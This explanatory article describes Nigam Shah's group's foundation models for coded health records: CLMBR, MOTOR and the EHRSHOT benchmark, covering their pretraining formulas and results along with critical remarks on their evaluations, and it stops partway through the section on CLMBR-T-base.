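# Nigam Shah's foundation models for electronic health records: CLMBR, MOTOR and EHRSHOT

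## What is a foundation model for coded medical records, and how did CLMBR work?

A foundation model for medical records is a neural network trained on the records of many patients. Developers train it once, for no particular prediction, and then adapt it to many separate tasks, such as predicting which patients will die in hospital, stay longer than a week or be readmitted within a month. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University and chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, leads the Shah Lab, which has built several such models and studies how to bring AI into clinical use safely, ethically and cost-effectively.

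Its models work on the structured electronic health record, or structured EHR. This is the coded part of a patient's file: diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory tests and visits, each entry with a time, without the doctors' notes and without images. An invented patient, a woman born in 1951, might have a record like this:

| Date | Codes |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2016 | 99213 (office visit), E11.9 (type 2 diabetes), 83036 (test of long-term blood sugar) |
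| 15 March 2016 | A10BA02 (metformin, a diabetes drug) |
| 2 November 2017 | 99213 (office visit), I10 (high blood pressure), C09AA03 (lisinopril) |
| 9 January 2019 | hospital admission, I50.9 (heart failure), C03CA01 (furosemide), 82565 (creatinine test) |

Hospitals store such codes in different ways, so many convert their data to OMOP, a common format for health records that lets a program written at one hospital run at another. However, *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) points out that the format holds only part of the original data.

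### Too few patients, and a dull rival

Suppose that on the evening of 9 January 2019, doctors want to predict whether this woman will need intensive care. The conventional method is a count-based baseline. An analyst makes a table of how often each code occurs in each patient's record, with a row for each patient and a column for each code, and fits a standard model to it. The model may be logistic regression, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results, or gradient-boosted trees (GBM), which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Counting the codes discards most of the information about the order of events.

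Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Any model needs examples of the outcome, and these are scarce. Rajkomar and colleagues, including Shah, studied 216,221 hospital stays at two American academic centres, of which 4,930 (2.3%) ended in death. For a rarer event at a single hospital, an analyst may have a few hundred cases and tens of thousands of columns. The team trained separate neural networks for each outcome and reached an AUROC of 0.95 for death in hospital at one centre, against 0.85 for a logistic model with 28 hand-chosen factors. But a model with so few factors is a weak baseline. Networks trained for a single task had barely outperformed models given the counts of all the codes, and this was the starting point for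 CLMBR.

Evidence from outside Stanford was similar. At the Mayo Clinic, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning and alternative learning strategies for retrospective real-world clinical data*, compared conventional models with neural networks on five clinical problems, though not all of their data were counts of codes. For a complication of colorectal surgery, with 13,399 cases, boosted trees scored 0.822 and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward, scored 0.805. For the time to first treatment in a form of leukaemia, trees scored 0.924 and the network 0.805. The network did slightly better only on opioid misuse, with roughly 100,000 cases, where it scored 0.909 against 0.907 for logistic regression.

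Chen and colleagues attributed this mainly to the small number of patients. They mentioned transfer learning as a possible remedy, which means taking a network already trained on other data and adjusting it with the few cases available. CLMBR applies a version of this idea by training first on the rest of the hospital's patients. Very few of them went to intensive care, but all of them have codes, and a model can train on codes without anyone labelling them.

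### From coded days to a list of numbers

CLMBR stands for clinical language model-based representations. Steinberg, Jung and colleagues published the final paper on it, *Language models are an effective representation learning technique*, in 2021, a year after a preprint titled *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique*. CLMBR is named after language models because it learns to predict the next day's codes much as a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, although it takes no text as input.

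This first training run, in which the network learns to predict parts of the records, is called pretraining. Its useful output is a patient representation, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises a record up to a given moment. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in detail.

The program first groups the codes by day. It also adds each code's broader categories, such as I50 (heart failure of any kind) for I50.9, so that what the network learns from common codes can help it interpret rarer codes in the same category. Every code has an embedding, a list of numbers that the network adjusts during training. The program averages the embeddings of each day's codes into one list, which has the same length however many codes the day has. Averaging discards the order of events within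 the day.

The program attaches several numbers to this average: the patient's age, the time since the previous recorded day (433 days for the invented patient's 2019 admission), the logarithms of both, and a marker for the first day of the record. Without these numbers, two visits a week apart would look the same as two visits ten years apart.

The resulting sequence of days goes into a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a recurrent network with learned "gates" that control how much of its running summary survives each step. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015), in *Doctor AI*, an earlier GRU model of patient records, write the update as

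$$h_i = z_i \circ h_{i-1} + (1 - z_i) \circ \tilde{h}_i$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ is the old summary, $\tilde{h}_i$ is a candidate for the new one, and $z_i$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how the two are mixed, entry by entry. Where $z_i$ is close to 1, the new summary mostly keeps the old value, so a diagnosis from 2016 can still affect the summary in 2019. A linear layer, which only computes weighted sums, then turns the summary into the patient representation, which had 800 numbers in the models that Guo and colleagues trained.

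What remains is the prediction. Let $d_i$ be the set of codes on a patient's $i$-th recorded day. The probability of the whole record splits into one factor per day:

$$P(d_1,\dots,d_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(d_i\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})$$

So far this is only the chain rule of probability, and it assumes nothing. The assumption comes in the next line, where the probability of a day splits into one factor per code:

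$$P(d_i\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})=\prod_{c}p_{i,c}^{\,y_{i,c}}\,(1-p_{i,c})^{1-y_{i,c}},\qquad p_{i,c}=\sigma(e_c\cdot r_{i-1})$$

The value $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if code $c$ occurs on day $i$ and 0 otherwise. To calculate the code's probability, $p_{i,c}$, the network multiplies the code's embedding $e_c$ entry by entry with the representation $r_{i-1}$ from the previous recorded day, adds up the products, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the numbers in the network so that the codes that occurred get high probabilities and the others get low ones.

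Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that the codes of one day are independent of each other once the history is known, which is false. If a doctor will prescribe exactly one of two equally likely antibiotics, the formula assigns a probability of one quarter to prescribing both and one quarter to prescribing neither. This would be a serious fault in a program that had to generate realistic patient records. It matters less for CLMBR, which is meant to produce representations, because a representation can encode the right probability for each antibiotic even though the formula gets the combination wrong.

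Predicting each of some twenty thousand codes separately, for every day of every record, takes a lot of computing. The hierarchy of medical codes makes this feasible. The network predicts the broad category first, and the narrower codes only within it. For example, if nothing from the heart failure group occurs on a given day, training can skip the codes in that group.

After pretraining, the developers freeze the network so that its weights no longer change. For each new task, they compute every patient's representation at the moment of prediction and train a linear head, a simple model such as logistic regression, on those representations. They can use the same set of representations for any number of tasks.

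### How it differs from its relatives

The earlier Doctor AI also used a GRU to predict what comes next from coded visits. But Choi and colleagues wanted to use the predictions themselves to aid diagnosis, so they simplified the target. Their network predicted 1,778 groups (1,183 of diagnoses and 595 of drugs) for the next visit, while CLMBR predicts individual codes and includes procedures and tests. They also used a softmax output, which forces the probabilities of all the groups to add up to 1. Five diagnoses in one visit must therefore share that total, while CLMBR can give each a probability near 1. CLMBR's finer target is harder to predict, and training on it makes the representation capture more detail about the patient.

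Another family of models, of which BEHRT and Med-BERT are the best known, hides some codes in the record and learns to fill them in. Fries (2025), a co-author of CLMBR, distinguishes this masked training from autoregressive training, in which a model predicts what comes next. A masked model can use codes from after the gap, while CLMBR learns to predict from the past alone, which is all a doctor has when making a forecast.

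The 2021 model did not use the notes or the values of laboratory tests, both of which a doctor would look at early on. The code 83036 in the invented record therefore shows that somebody measured the woman's blood sugar, but not whether the result was normal or alarming.

### What the 2021 experiment found

Steinberg and colleagues used 3.4 million patient records from Stanford and a vocabulary of 21,664 codes. They chose five outcomes to predict, including long hospital admissions and readmissions, and split the data by time so that the test cases came later than the training cases, as they would in real use.

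CLMBR was compared with four other methods. One used plain counts of codes. Two were older ways of compressing a record: word2vec, which gives each code a list of numbers based on the codes that tend to occur near it, and latent semantic indexing (LSI), which reduces the large table of patients and codes to a much narrower one. The last was a GRU, a type of recurrent network, trained end to end from scratch on the one outcome. The comparison with the GRU matters most for the argument because it separates the benefit of pretraining from the benefit of using a recurrent network.

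Compared with the counts, CLMBR improved AUROC on the five tasks by 0.018, 0.009, 0.045, 0.005 and 0.056. *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* reports a mean relative improvement of 3.5%. The mean absolute gain is about 0.027, which means that CLMBR correctly orders about 27 more of every thousand pairs of patients in which one has the outcome and the other does not. The gains varied considerably. Two tasks account for three quarters of the total, and on two others the gain is below 0.01, which few clinicians would notice.

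When the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets for the tasks, the average gain rose to 19% at the smallest sizes. This figure is again relative, and it probably overstates CLMBR's advantage somewhat, because a baseline close to guessing leaves a lot of room for improvement. Still, a larger gain with less data makes sense. With a hundred patients and thousands of columns, a count-based model cannot learn that metformin and insulin both point to diabetes unless both appear among those patients. CLMBR has already learned such connections from other patients' records, so its head only has to find a weight for each number in the representation.

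Logistic regression on CLMBR's representation was mostly enough to predict outcomes, and the pretraining formula suggests why. The probability of each code is $\sigma(e_c\cdot r_{i-1})$, which is itself logistic regression on the representation. Pretraining therefore amounts to fitting thousands of logistic regressions at once on the same list of numbers, and the GRU has to produce numbers whose weighted sums are informative. An outcome such as a transfer to intensive care is similar enough to the codes that another weighted sum can predict it. On the full training data, however, boosted trees on the same representation still did better than logistic regression for long admissions and readmissions.

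The authors named two limits themselves: all the data came from one institution, and five outcomes are few.

### Do the models age better?

A model learns from past patients, so it can become less accurate as hospitals change. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth version of the ICD, the standard list of diagnosis codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that accuracy had been falling slowly and dropped markedly after the switch. Guo and colleagues cite a sepsis alarm that Epic, a large vendor of record software, developed using data from 2013 to 2015. The alarm did worse than expected at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019 and produced many false alerts.

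Guo and colleagues asked whether pretraining helps with this. The team, from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and Stanford, included Steinberg and Shah and again used Stanford's records, so the study is not an independent test of CLMBR. They pretrained on records from 2009 to 2012 and trained logistic regression heads on adult admissions from the same years. They then tested the models, without updating them, on admissions from 2013 to 2016 and from 2017 to 2021. The four outcomes were death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days. The baseline was a fairly careful logistic regression on counts, which sorted the codes into four time windows before the prediction and included flags for abnormal laboratory results.

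They tried CLMBR with a GRU and also with a transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence at once and learns how much weight each earlier step should have. The main results are for the transformer. It ranked patients better than the counts did on three of the four outcomes, in the early years and in the later ones, with readmission as the exception. The loss of AUROC over time looked like this:

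| Outcome | Test years | CLMBR | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 2013–2021, average | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The abstract reports an average decay of 3% for CLMBR and 7% for counts after five to nine years. That average covers only long stays and intensive care, the tasks that showed a clear decline. For readmission, the comparison is reversed by a sizable margin, and counts would have been the better choice for a readmission model in 2012.

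Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, was also mixed. A model can rank patients correctly but predict a 30% risk for a group in which 15% have the outcome, and a hospital that acts above a fixed threshold will then treat the wrong number of people. CLMBR was sometimes worse calibrated than the count-based models. It matched or beat transformers trained from scratch on each outcome on every measure, except calibration for long stays and deaths in 2017–2021.

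The authors suspect that the representation captures relations between codes that change more slowly than the codes themselves. This is plausible, and one of their side results fits it. For long stays and intensive care, networks that were better at predicting the next day's codes also had heads that did better on the clinical task. For deaths, the link ranged from weak to strong.

Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining data, from 36,000 patients to 1.8 million. The GRU did better with the small sets and the transformer with the large ones, which helps explain why the version the group later released, CLMBR-T-base, is a transformer. The larger sets also included data from closer to the test years (the largest ran to 2019, the smallest stopped in 2012), so some of the improvement with size may come from fresher data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and add that both networks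 had the same advantage. The largest of these models had 42 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 175 billion for the language model GPT-3.

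## How does MOTOR predict when a medical event will happen?

The task models built on CLMBR predicted whether an event would happen within a fixed period, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. For a disease that develops over years, doctors also want to know when it is likely to appear. Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2024) presented MOTOR (Many Outcome Time Oriented Representations), a second foundation model from Shah's group, for this purpose. It is a time-to-event model, which estimates when an event will happen as well as whether it will.

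### What a yes-or-no forecast wastes

Suppose doctors want to know whether the invented patient, who entered hospital with heart failure in January 2019, will have a stroke within five years. Three years later she moves to another city and her record stops. Statisticians call her record censored because it ends before a stroke appears in it. They know only that she went at least three years without one, so her yes-or-no label for a five-year forecast is unknown. Developers can leave her out, which discards three years of stroke-free data, or label her a no, which may be wrong. Yes-or-no labels also lose information about patients who do have a stroke, because the label is the same whether the stroke came after a week or after four years. Gensheimer and Narasimhan (2018), in *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks*, add that a model trained on such labels needs retraining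 for each new forecast period.

Leaving censored patients out also biases the results, because the longer an event takes, the more likely the record is to end first. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 patients, about 31% of them censored, with a true median waiting time of 25 units. The estimated median was 22 when censored patients were dropped and 25.1 with a standard method that keeps them.

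### Hazard and survival

Time-to-event models work with the hazard, which is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among people who have not yet had it. The survival function is the chance that the event has not happened by a given time, whether or not the event is death. With $T$ for the time of the event, Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*, write the hazard $h(t)$ and the survival function $S(t)$ as

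$$h(t)=\lim_{\Delta t\to 0}\frac{P(t\le T<t+\Delta t\mid T\ge t)}{\Delta t},\qquad S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(z)\,dz\right)$$

A hazard that could take any shape over time would be hard to learn from limited data. MOTOR therefore uses a piecewise exponential model, an idea that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It cuts the future into pieces and gives each piece a constant hazard, so the integral becomes a simple sum. For example, if the woman's hazard of a stroke is 0.02 a year in the first year and 0.05 a year in the second, her chance of reaching the end of the second year without one is

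$$S(2)=\exp(-(0.02\times 1+0.05\times 1))=\exp(-0.07)\approx 0.932$$

Her risk over two years is therefore about 6.8%. The same two hazards also give her risk over six months (1.0%) or any other period up to two years, with no retraining.

To fit the hazards, the developers need a score for how well they match each patient's record. This is the likelihood:

$$L=h(t)^{d}\,S(t)$$

Here $t$ is the time of the event or the end of the record, and $d$ is 1 for an observed event and 0 for a censored patient. If the woman has a stroke after 18 months, her likelihood is $0.05\times\exp(-0.045)\approx 0.048$. If her record ends after 18 months without a stroke, the first factor disappears and the likelihood is $\exp(-0.045)\approx 0.956$. Training adjusts the hazards to maximize the product of all patients' likelihoods. For a group of patients who share one constant hazard, the best value is the number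 of events divided by the total time at risk, so five strokes in 100 patient-years give a hazard of 0.05 a year. A censored patient adds time at risk to this calculation but no event.

The formula assumes that the time a record ends is unrelated to the time of the event. This assumption is standard, but real records can violate it, for instance when patients stop coming because they are too ill to travel.

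### Pretraining on 8,192 codes

Like CLMBR, MOTOR makes up for the shortage of cases by pretraining on everything else in the records, but with a different target. After each event in a patient's record, it estimates how long it will be until each of 8,192 codes next occurs.

This trains the network to predict further ahead than next-code pretraining does. On the day the woman enters hospital with heart failure, the next codes will mostly be more blood tests and drugs from the same stay. A network can predict these codes well with little information about the next five years. MOTOR must also estimate how long after that day a code for kidney failure or a hip fracture will appear. Fries, a co-first author of MOTOR, suggested in a 2025 lecture why this matters for medical records in particular. Language models can learn long-range patterns from next-word prediction alone, but with billions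 of parameters and at least 500 billion words or word fragments. MOTOR has 143 million parameters and far less data.

The network is a transformer with a causal mask, which blocks access to anything after the moment of prediction. The team found that without the mask, models quickly learn to use information from the future and then fail on real data. Timestamps in hospital records can cause the same problem. A billing code may carry the date of admission even though staff entered it at discharge, so the team moved billing codes to the end of each visit. If an event was stamped 12:00 AM, they moved it to 11:59 PM, because midnight often means that nobody recorded the hour.

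The team selected the 8,192 codes by ranking candidates by conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a code remains when you know whether the patient has its broader category. If every patient with the category also has the code, the code adds no information and scores zero. Common codes that split the patients in their category more evenly score highest. The team left out the codes for the diseases it planned to test on, which makes the tests harder.

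### One list of numbers for each disease

With thousands of codes, several time pieces and a prediction after every event, the model has to produce an enormous number of hazards. It calculates each of them as

$$\log\lambda_{jkp}=M_{jp}\cdot\beta_k$$

Here $\lambda_{jkp}$ is the hazard of code $k$ in time piece $p$, estimated after event $j$. The list $M_{jp}$ describes the patient's state in that piece, and the network computes it from the patient representation using weighted sums. Each code has its own list $\beta_k$, which is the same for all patients and pieces. Using the logarithm guarantees a positive hazard.

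Real lists have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Let $\beta$ for stroke be (1.2, −0.3), and let the woman's state be (−3, 1) in the first year and (−2, 2) in the second. The products are −3.9 and −3.0, and the hazards are $e^{-3.9}\approx 0.02$ and $e^{-3.0}\approx 0.05$, as in the example above. Her hazard changes because her state changes, while $\beta$ stays the same.

This factorisation reduces the number of weights. The team tried 8 and 16 pieces, and 256 and 512 entries for $\beta$. Without the factorisation, each of the 8,192 codes would need 768 weights per piece, one for each number in the patient representation. With 8 pieces, that comes to about 50 million weights. With the factorisation and 512 entries in $\beta$, the conversion to $M$ takes about 3 million weights, which all codes share, and the $\beta$ lists take about 4 million. However, all diseases then have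 to share the same set of time patterns. Steinberg and colleagues consider this reasonable because the risk factors for a disease mostly stay the same over time.

It also lets developers predict the time to a disease that was not among the pretraining codes by keeping the whole network fixed and fitting only one new $\beta$. The team calls this a linear probe. It works like CLMBR's linear head but predicts hazards instead of yes-or-no probabilities. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts all the pretrained weights for the new task. It takes more computing and gained little in the tests. On the Stanford records, its largest advantage over the probe was 0.013, for lupus.

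### How the team tested it

The group ran the tests itself. It pretrained one model on records from Stanford and another on Merative, a commercial database of American insurance claims, which contain diagnoses, drugs and procedures for billing. Merative covers 78 million patients, and the group used about 55 million of them for training. The Stanford data cover 2.7 million patients from 2014 to 2022 and about 4.5 billion events. The paper's main text gives 2.4 billion, but the training, validation and test sets listed in its appendix add up to 4.5 billion, the same total as in Fries, Morse and colleagues (2024), *Self-Service Data Science in the EHR with Multimodal Patient Embeddings*.

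There were 19 prediction tasks, each starting at the end of a randomly chosen visit. Six were to predict the time until a diagnosis of coeliac disease, heart attack, lupus, fatty liver disease, pancreatic cancer or stroke. The other 13, which were possible only with the Stanford data, were to predict the time until a radiology note mentioned a finding such as pneumonia or a fracture.

The five baselines were Cox regression, which assumes that the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant over time; random survival forests, which combine many decision trees; and three neural networks (DeepSurv, DeepHit and DSM). All five received counts of codes over the whole record. These counts omit dates, so some of MOTOR's advantage may come from having them. Guo and colleagues gave their baseline for CLMBR a stronger input, with separate counts for four time windows.

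The main measure was the time-dependent C statistic. At each time $t$, it compares patients who have the event at that moment with patients who have not had it by then. $\mathrm{AUC}(t)$ is the AUROC for telling these two groups apart, and the statistic averages it over time:

$$C=\frac{\int \mathrm{AUC}(t)\,w(t)\,dt}{\int w(t)\,dt},\qquad w(t)=f(t)\,S(t)$$

The weight $w(t)$ is the rate of events at time $t$, $f(t)$, multiplied by the share of patients still without one. The scale is the same as for AUROC. The Stanford results for the six diagnoses, with the strongest baseline, were:

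| Outcome | Random survival forests | MOTOR's network without pretraining | Same network, next-code pretraining | MOTOR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coeliac disease | 0.729 | 0.696 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Heart attack | 0.836 | 0.795 | 0.862 | 0.887 |
| Lupus | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.802 | 0.821 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.824 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
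| Stroke | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.875 |

MOTOR beat all five baselines on all six diagnoses, in both databases, by statistically significant margins. The paper reports an average relative gain of 4.6% over the best earlier methods across the 19 tasks, which matches the average gain over random survival forests on the Stanford data. The gain was about 7% for the six diagnoses and 3.4% for the radiology findings.

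### Where the gain comes from

Without pretraining (the second column of scores), the same network does worse than random survival forests on four of the six diagnoses, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. It does better on lupus and on fatty liver disease, which has by far the most cases (about 22,000, compared with 2,163 for pancreatic cancer). Its predicted probabilities were also far off for several diseases, which is common when large networks are trained on few cases.

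On the insurance claims, where most diseases had tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, the network without pretraining beat all five baselines on every diagnosis. Pretraining helped by only 0.015 on average, compared with 0.072 at Stanford. This fits the CLMBR experiments, which suggest that pretraining helps most when labelled cases are scarce. But the two databases also differ in other ways, since claims lack much of the detail in hospital records.

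Most of the benefit at Stanford comes from pretraining itself, and a smaller part from predicting times rather than the next code. Pretraining the network to predict the next code raised the average score from 0.787 to 0.843, and pretraining it to predict times raised the score further, to 0.859. The paper reports the second improvement as a relative gain of 2.0%. It was statistically significant for four diseases but not for fatty liver disease or pancreatic cancer. A hospital that already has a good next-code model would gain something from switching to MOTOR, but much less than one that starts from counts.

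The linear probe needed only 5% of the labelled cases to match random survival forests trained on all of them. On the largest Stanford diagnosis task, it was also ten times faster to train. But performance fell quickly when the team pretrained MOTOR on only 5%, 10% or 25% of the patients. Even 5% of the Stanford training set is about 96,000 patients, so a small hospital would struggle to pretrain a good model of its own, though it could adapt an existing MOTOR with few labelled cases.

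### Later patients and another hospital

The team trained the Stanford models on data up to September 2022, then tested them without updates on the following nine months. The average score over the six diagnoses fell from 0.803 to 0.715 for random survival forests and from 0.859 to 0.838 for the fine-tuned MOTOR. MOTOR's smaller drop agrees with what Guo and colleagues found for CLMBR on most outcomes, although nine months is a short test for a model that forecasts over years.

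The team also tested MOTOR on another hospital's data, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a medical centre in Boston. They kept the Stanford network fixed and fitted only a new $\beta$ for each disease on the Boston data, but trained the baselines from scratch on that data. Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) call this "a rather extreme case of model transfer" in the preprint of *MOTOR*, because 55% of the features in the Stanford data are absent from MIMIC-IV. MOTOR had the highest score on all six diagnoses. It scored 0.828 for pancreatic cancer, against 0.748 for the best baseline, and 0.850 for heart attack, against 0.820.

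For coeliac disease the scores were 0.628 and 0.625, effectively a tie. MIMIC-IV has only 142 coeliac cases, and if the team set aside 15% of patients for testing, as it did with the other databases, only about 21 were left for scoring the models. The lupus result (0.819 against 0.807) is based on 166 cases and is nearly as uncertain. The results for heart attack and stroke, with about 2,000 cases each, are better evidence that the representation transfers. Still, one successful transfer is weak evidence about hospitals in general. The developers warn on the model card for the released weights, Shah Lab's *MOTOR-T-Base*, that the model may not generalise well to other hospitals and populations.

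The team also compared MOTOR with random survival forests among Stanford patients grouped by sex, race and ethnicity. MOTOR scored higher for every group except American Indian or Alaska Native patients, for whom it scored 0.787 and the forests scored 0.810. That group was so small that the true difference could be large in either direction. For African American patients, the score rose from 0.761 with the forests to 0.834 with MOTOR, which was still below the 0.850 for white patients.

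### Good rankings, unreliable risks

The C statistic measures only ranking, and two choices in the experiments make the predicted risks themselves less trustworthy.

First, the team treated death as censoring. A patient who dies of cancer then counts as someone who might still have a stroke after their record ends. This inflates the estimated risk of stroke, especially in old or very ill patients, who often die of something else first. Alligon and colleagues cite an analysis of relapse after blood stem cell transplants in which treating death as censoring gave a five-year risk of 51.5%, while properly counting it as an event that rules out relapse gave 31.6%. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit every setting.

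The other choice has a larger effect. Most patients never get a given disease, and the full data would have produced millions of mostly censored examples, too many for most of the baselines. The team therefore dropped most of the censored patients from the task data, leaving four for every case. If $d$ is the fraction dropped and $C$ is now the time of censoring, the hazard in the thinned data, $\tilde h(t)$, relates to the true one as

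$$\frac{\tilde h(t)}{h(t)}=\frac{1}{1-d\,P(C<T\mid C>t,\,T>t)}$$

The Stanford data contain 3,453 coeliac cases. If a million patients were eligible, cases would make up 0.35% of them. Cases make up 20% of the thinned sample, so the formula would give a starting hazard about 58 times too high. The distortion also changes over time, so dividing by a constant would not remove it.

The ranking of the methods should still hold, because all of them were trained and scored on the same thinned data. A further check supports this for MOTOR, whose average score fell by less than 0.01 when the team removed cases until 98% of the examples were censored. But the paper's calibration results, in which MOTOR did well, also come from the thinned data. A hospital that wanted to tell a patient her actual risk would have to refit $\beta$ on a realistic mix of patients and check the predicted probabilities on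 that mix.

Half of the pancreatic cancer diagnoses in the Stanford test came within six months of the prediction, and MOTOR's lead over the baselines was largest at short horizons. Some of these patients were probably already having tests for the disease. For them, a high score reflects MOTOR recognising an investigation in progress, which is easier than predicting a cancer years before anyone suspects it.

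## What did the EHRSHOT release make public, and why?

Most of the results so far come from Shah's own group, which ran its tests largely on Stanford records that outsiders could not see. In 2023 the group released EHRSHOT (pronounced "earshot"), which consists of a set of patient records, a version of CLMBR and the code for testing the model on those records. Other researchers could then run the tests themselves.

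### The case for sharing

The group had just surveyed the field in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which covers 84 models published before March 2023. Fifty worked on medical text. The other 34 produced patient representations, 27 of them mainly from structured records. Developers had released the weights of almost all the text models but very few of the other 34. Wornow, Xu and colleagues attribute the scarcity to privacy concerns and the incompatible formats of hospital records. They found the models by following citations and searching by hand, so the counts are not exhaustive.

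Without the weights, outsiders can hardly check developers' claims. The survey lists six supposed benefits of foundation models: better predictions, less need for labelled data, cheaper deployment, new applications, the ability to combine several kinds of data, and new ways for people to interact with the software. Almost all of the 34 models came with evidence of better predictions, and many with evidence that they needed fewer labels. Wornow and colleagues found little evidence for the other four benefits. Papers also rarely used the same tasks, and two papers could define the same task, such as predicting a long stay, in different ways. A researcher who doubted a result had to pretrain the model again on other patients' data. If the new result was worse, it was hard to know whether the model or the data was the cause.

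A small hospital gains more from the data behind a shared model than from the computing it saves. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) also says that most hospitals lack the computing power to pretrain such models themselves, but its own figures weaken this point. Pretraining the released model took about four days on a single Nvidia V100, a 2017 graphics processor that a hospital could rent for that long for a few hundred dollars. Data from enough patients is harder to get. The released model learned from 2.57 million patients, and MOTOR got worse quickly when its developers pretrained it on a quarter of Stanford's patients or fewer.

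The public datasets of the time were a poor substitute. MIMIC-III covers about 40,000 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, and eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb also come from intensive care. MIMIC-IV includes other departments, but only for patients who came to intensive care or the emergency department. Two British collections, CPRD and UK Biobank, follow people for years, but researchers need an approved study protocol to use them and have not agreed on common tasks for them.

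Shah and seven colleagues repeated the argument in *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), an article for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). They call the problem an "evaluation gap" and add that each research team using MIMIC usually splits the patients into training and test sets in its own way. One team's model may therefore have been pretrained on patients in another team's test set, so a fair comparison requires pretraining from scratch.

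### 6,739 patients and 15 tasks

EHRSHOT contains the coded timelines of 6,739 Stanford patients aged 19 to 88, with 41.6 million events and 921,499 visits. Each row of the file has a patient number, a time, a code and, if there is one, a value such as a test result. The dataset does not include notes or images.

Wornow and colleagues calculate that an average EHRSHOT patient has 2.3 times as many events and 95.2 times as many visits as an average MIMIC-IV patient. The visit figure needs caution because Stanford HAI reports 441,680 visits for EHRSHOT and two later datasets combined, less than half the number the paper reports for EHRSHOT alone. The group has probably changed how it counts visits. The paper's average timeline of 59 years runs from birth to the last recorded event, so it is the patient's age at that event.

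The 15 tasks fall into four groups. The shares of positive examples in this table come from Shah Lab's *Benchmark Tasks*:

| Group | What the model predicts | Moment of prediction | Positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital operations | Stay of seven days or more, transfer to intensive care, readmission within 30 days | End of the day of admission (for readmission, of discharge) | 4.5–25.3% |
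| Laboratory results | Low platelets, high potassium, low blood sugar, low sodium, anaemia | Just before the result | 1.5–69.0% |
| New diagnoses | High blood pressure, high blood fats, pancreatic cancer, coeliac disease, lupus or heart attack within a year | End of the day of discharge | 1.3–13.7% |
| Chest X-rays | Which of 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture, apply to the report | 24 hours before the report | 65.5% |

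The group split the patients into fixed training, validation and test sets (2,295, 2,232 and 2,212 patients) and applied the same split to the whole Stanford database before pretraining, so the released model was not trained on the test patients' records. The group has kept this split for its later datasets and models.

Some labels changed between the paper and the public release. Shah Lab describes the new counts as slightly different, but for anaemia the number of abnormal results in the training set rose from 9,544 to 49,028, out of 70,501. Scores on the laboratory tasks are comparable only if they are based on the same labels.

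A larger weakness is that the group chose patients to fit the tasks. It aimed for at least 128 patients with each outcome in each of the three sets. For rare outcomes, it dropped patients without the outcome until there was one positive example for every five negative ones, and it favored patients it had already picked for another task. The selected patients are unusually ill, with an average of 6,174 events each, compared with 706 in the whole database. Someone chosen for having lupus also serves as a negative example for pancreatic cancer, so the tests mostly compare ill people with other ill people.

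The selection also makes a model's flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. In EHRSHOT, 3.8% of the examples for pancreatic cancer are positive. If a model caught 80% of the cases and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, about 24% of the flagged patients would have the cancer. In a hospital where one patient in a thousand gets the diagnosis, fewer than 1% of the patients flagged by the same model would have it. The model's AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is.

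### CLMBR-T-base

The released model, CLMBR-T-base, has 141 million parameters and uses a transformer where the original CLMBR used a GRU. It also processes events one at a time instead of a day at a time. The invented patient, for example, has four codes on 9 January 2019. The 2021 program would average them before passing them to the network, while CLMBR-T-base processes them individually and produces a new representation, a list of 768 numbers, after each.

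Unlike the 2021 model, the released model can use test results. For each laboratory test, the program sorts all the values in the database into ten groups of equal size and gives each group its own code. A creatinine result in the top tenth, which may mean failing kidneys, has a different code from one in the middle.

Pretraining still consists of predicting what comes next, but the formula is different. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th event, $r_i$ the representation after it and $e_c$ the embedding of code $c$, the probability that the next event has code $c$ is

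$$P(x_{i+1}=c\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)=\frac{\exp(r_i\cdot e_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(r_i\cdot e_{c'})}$$

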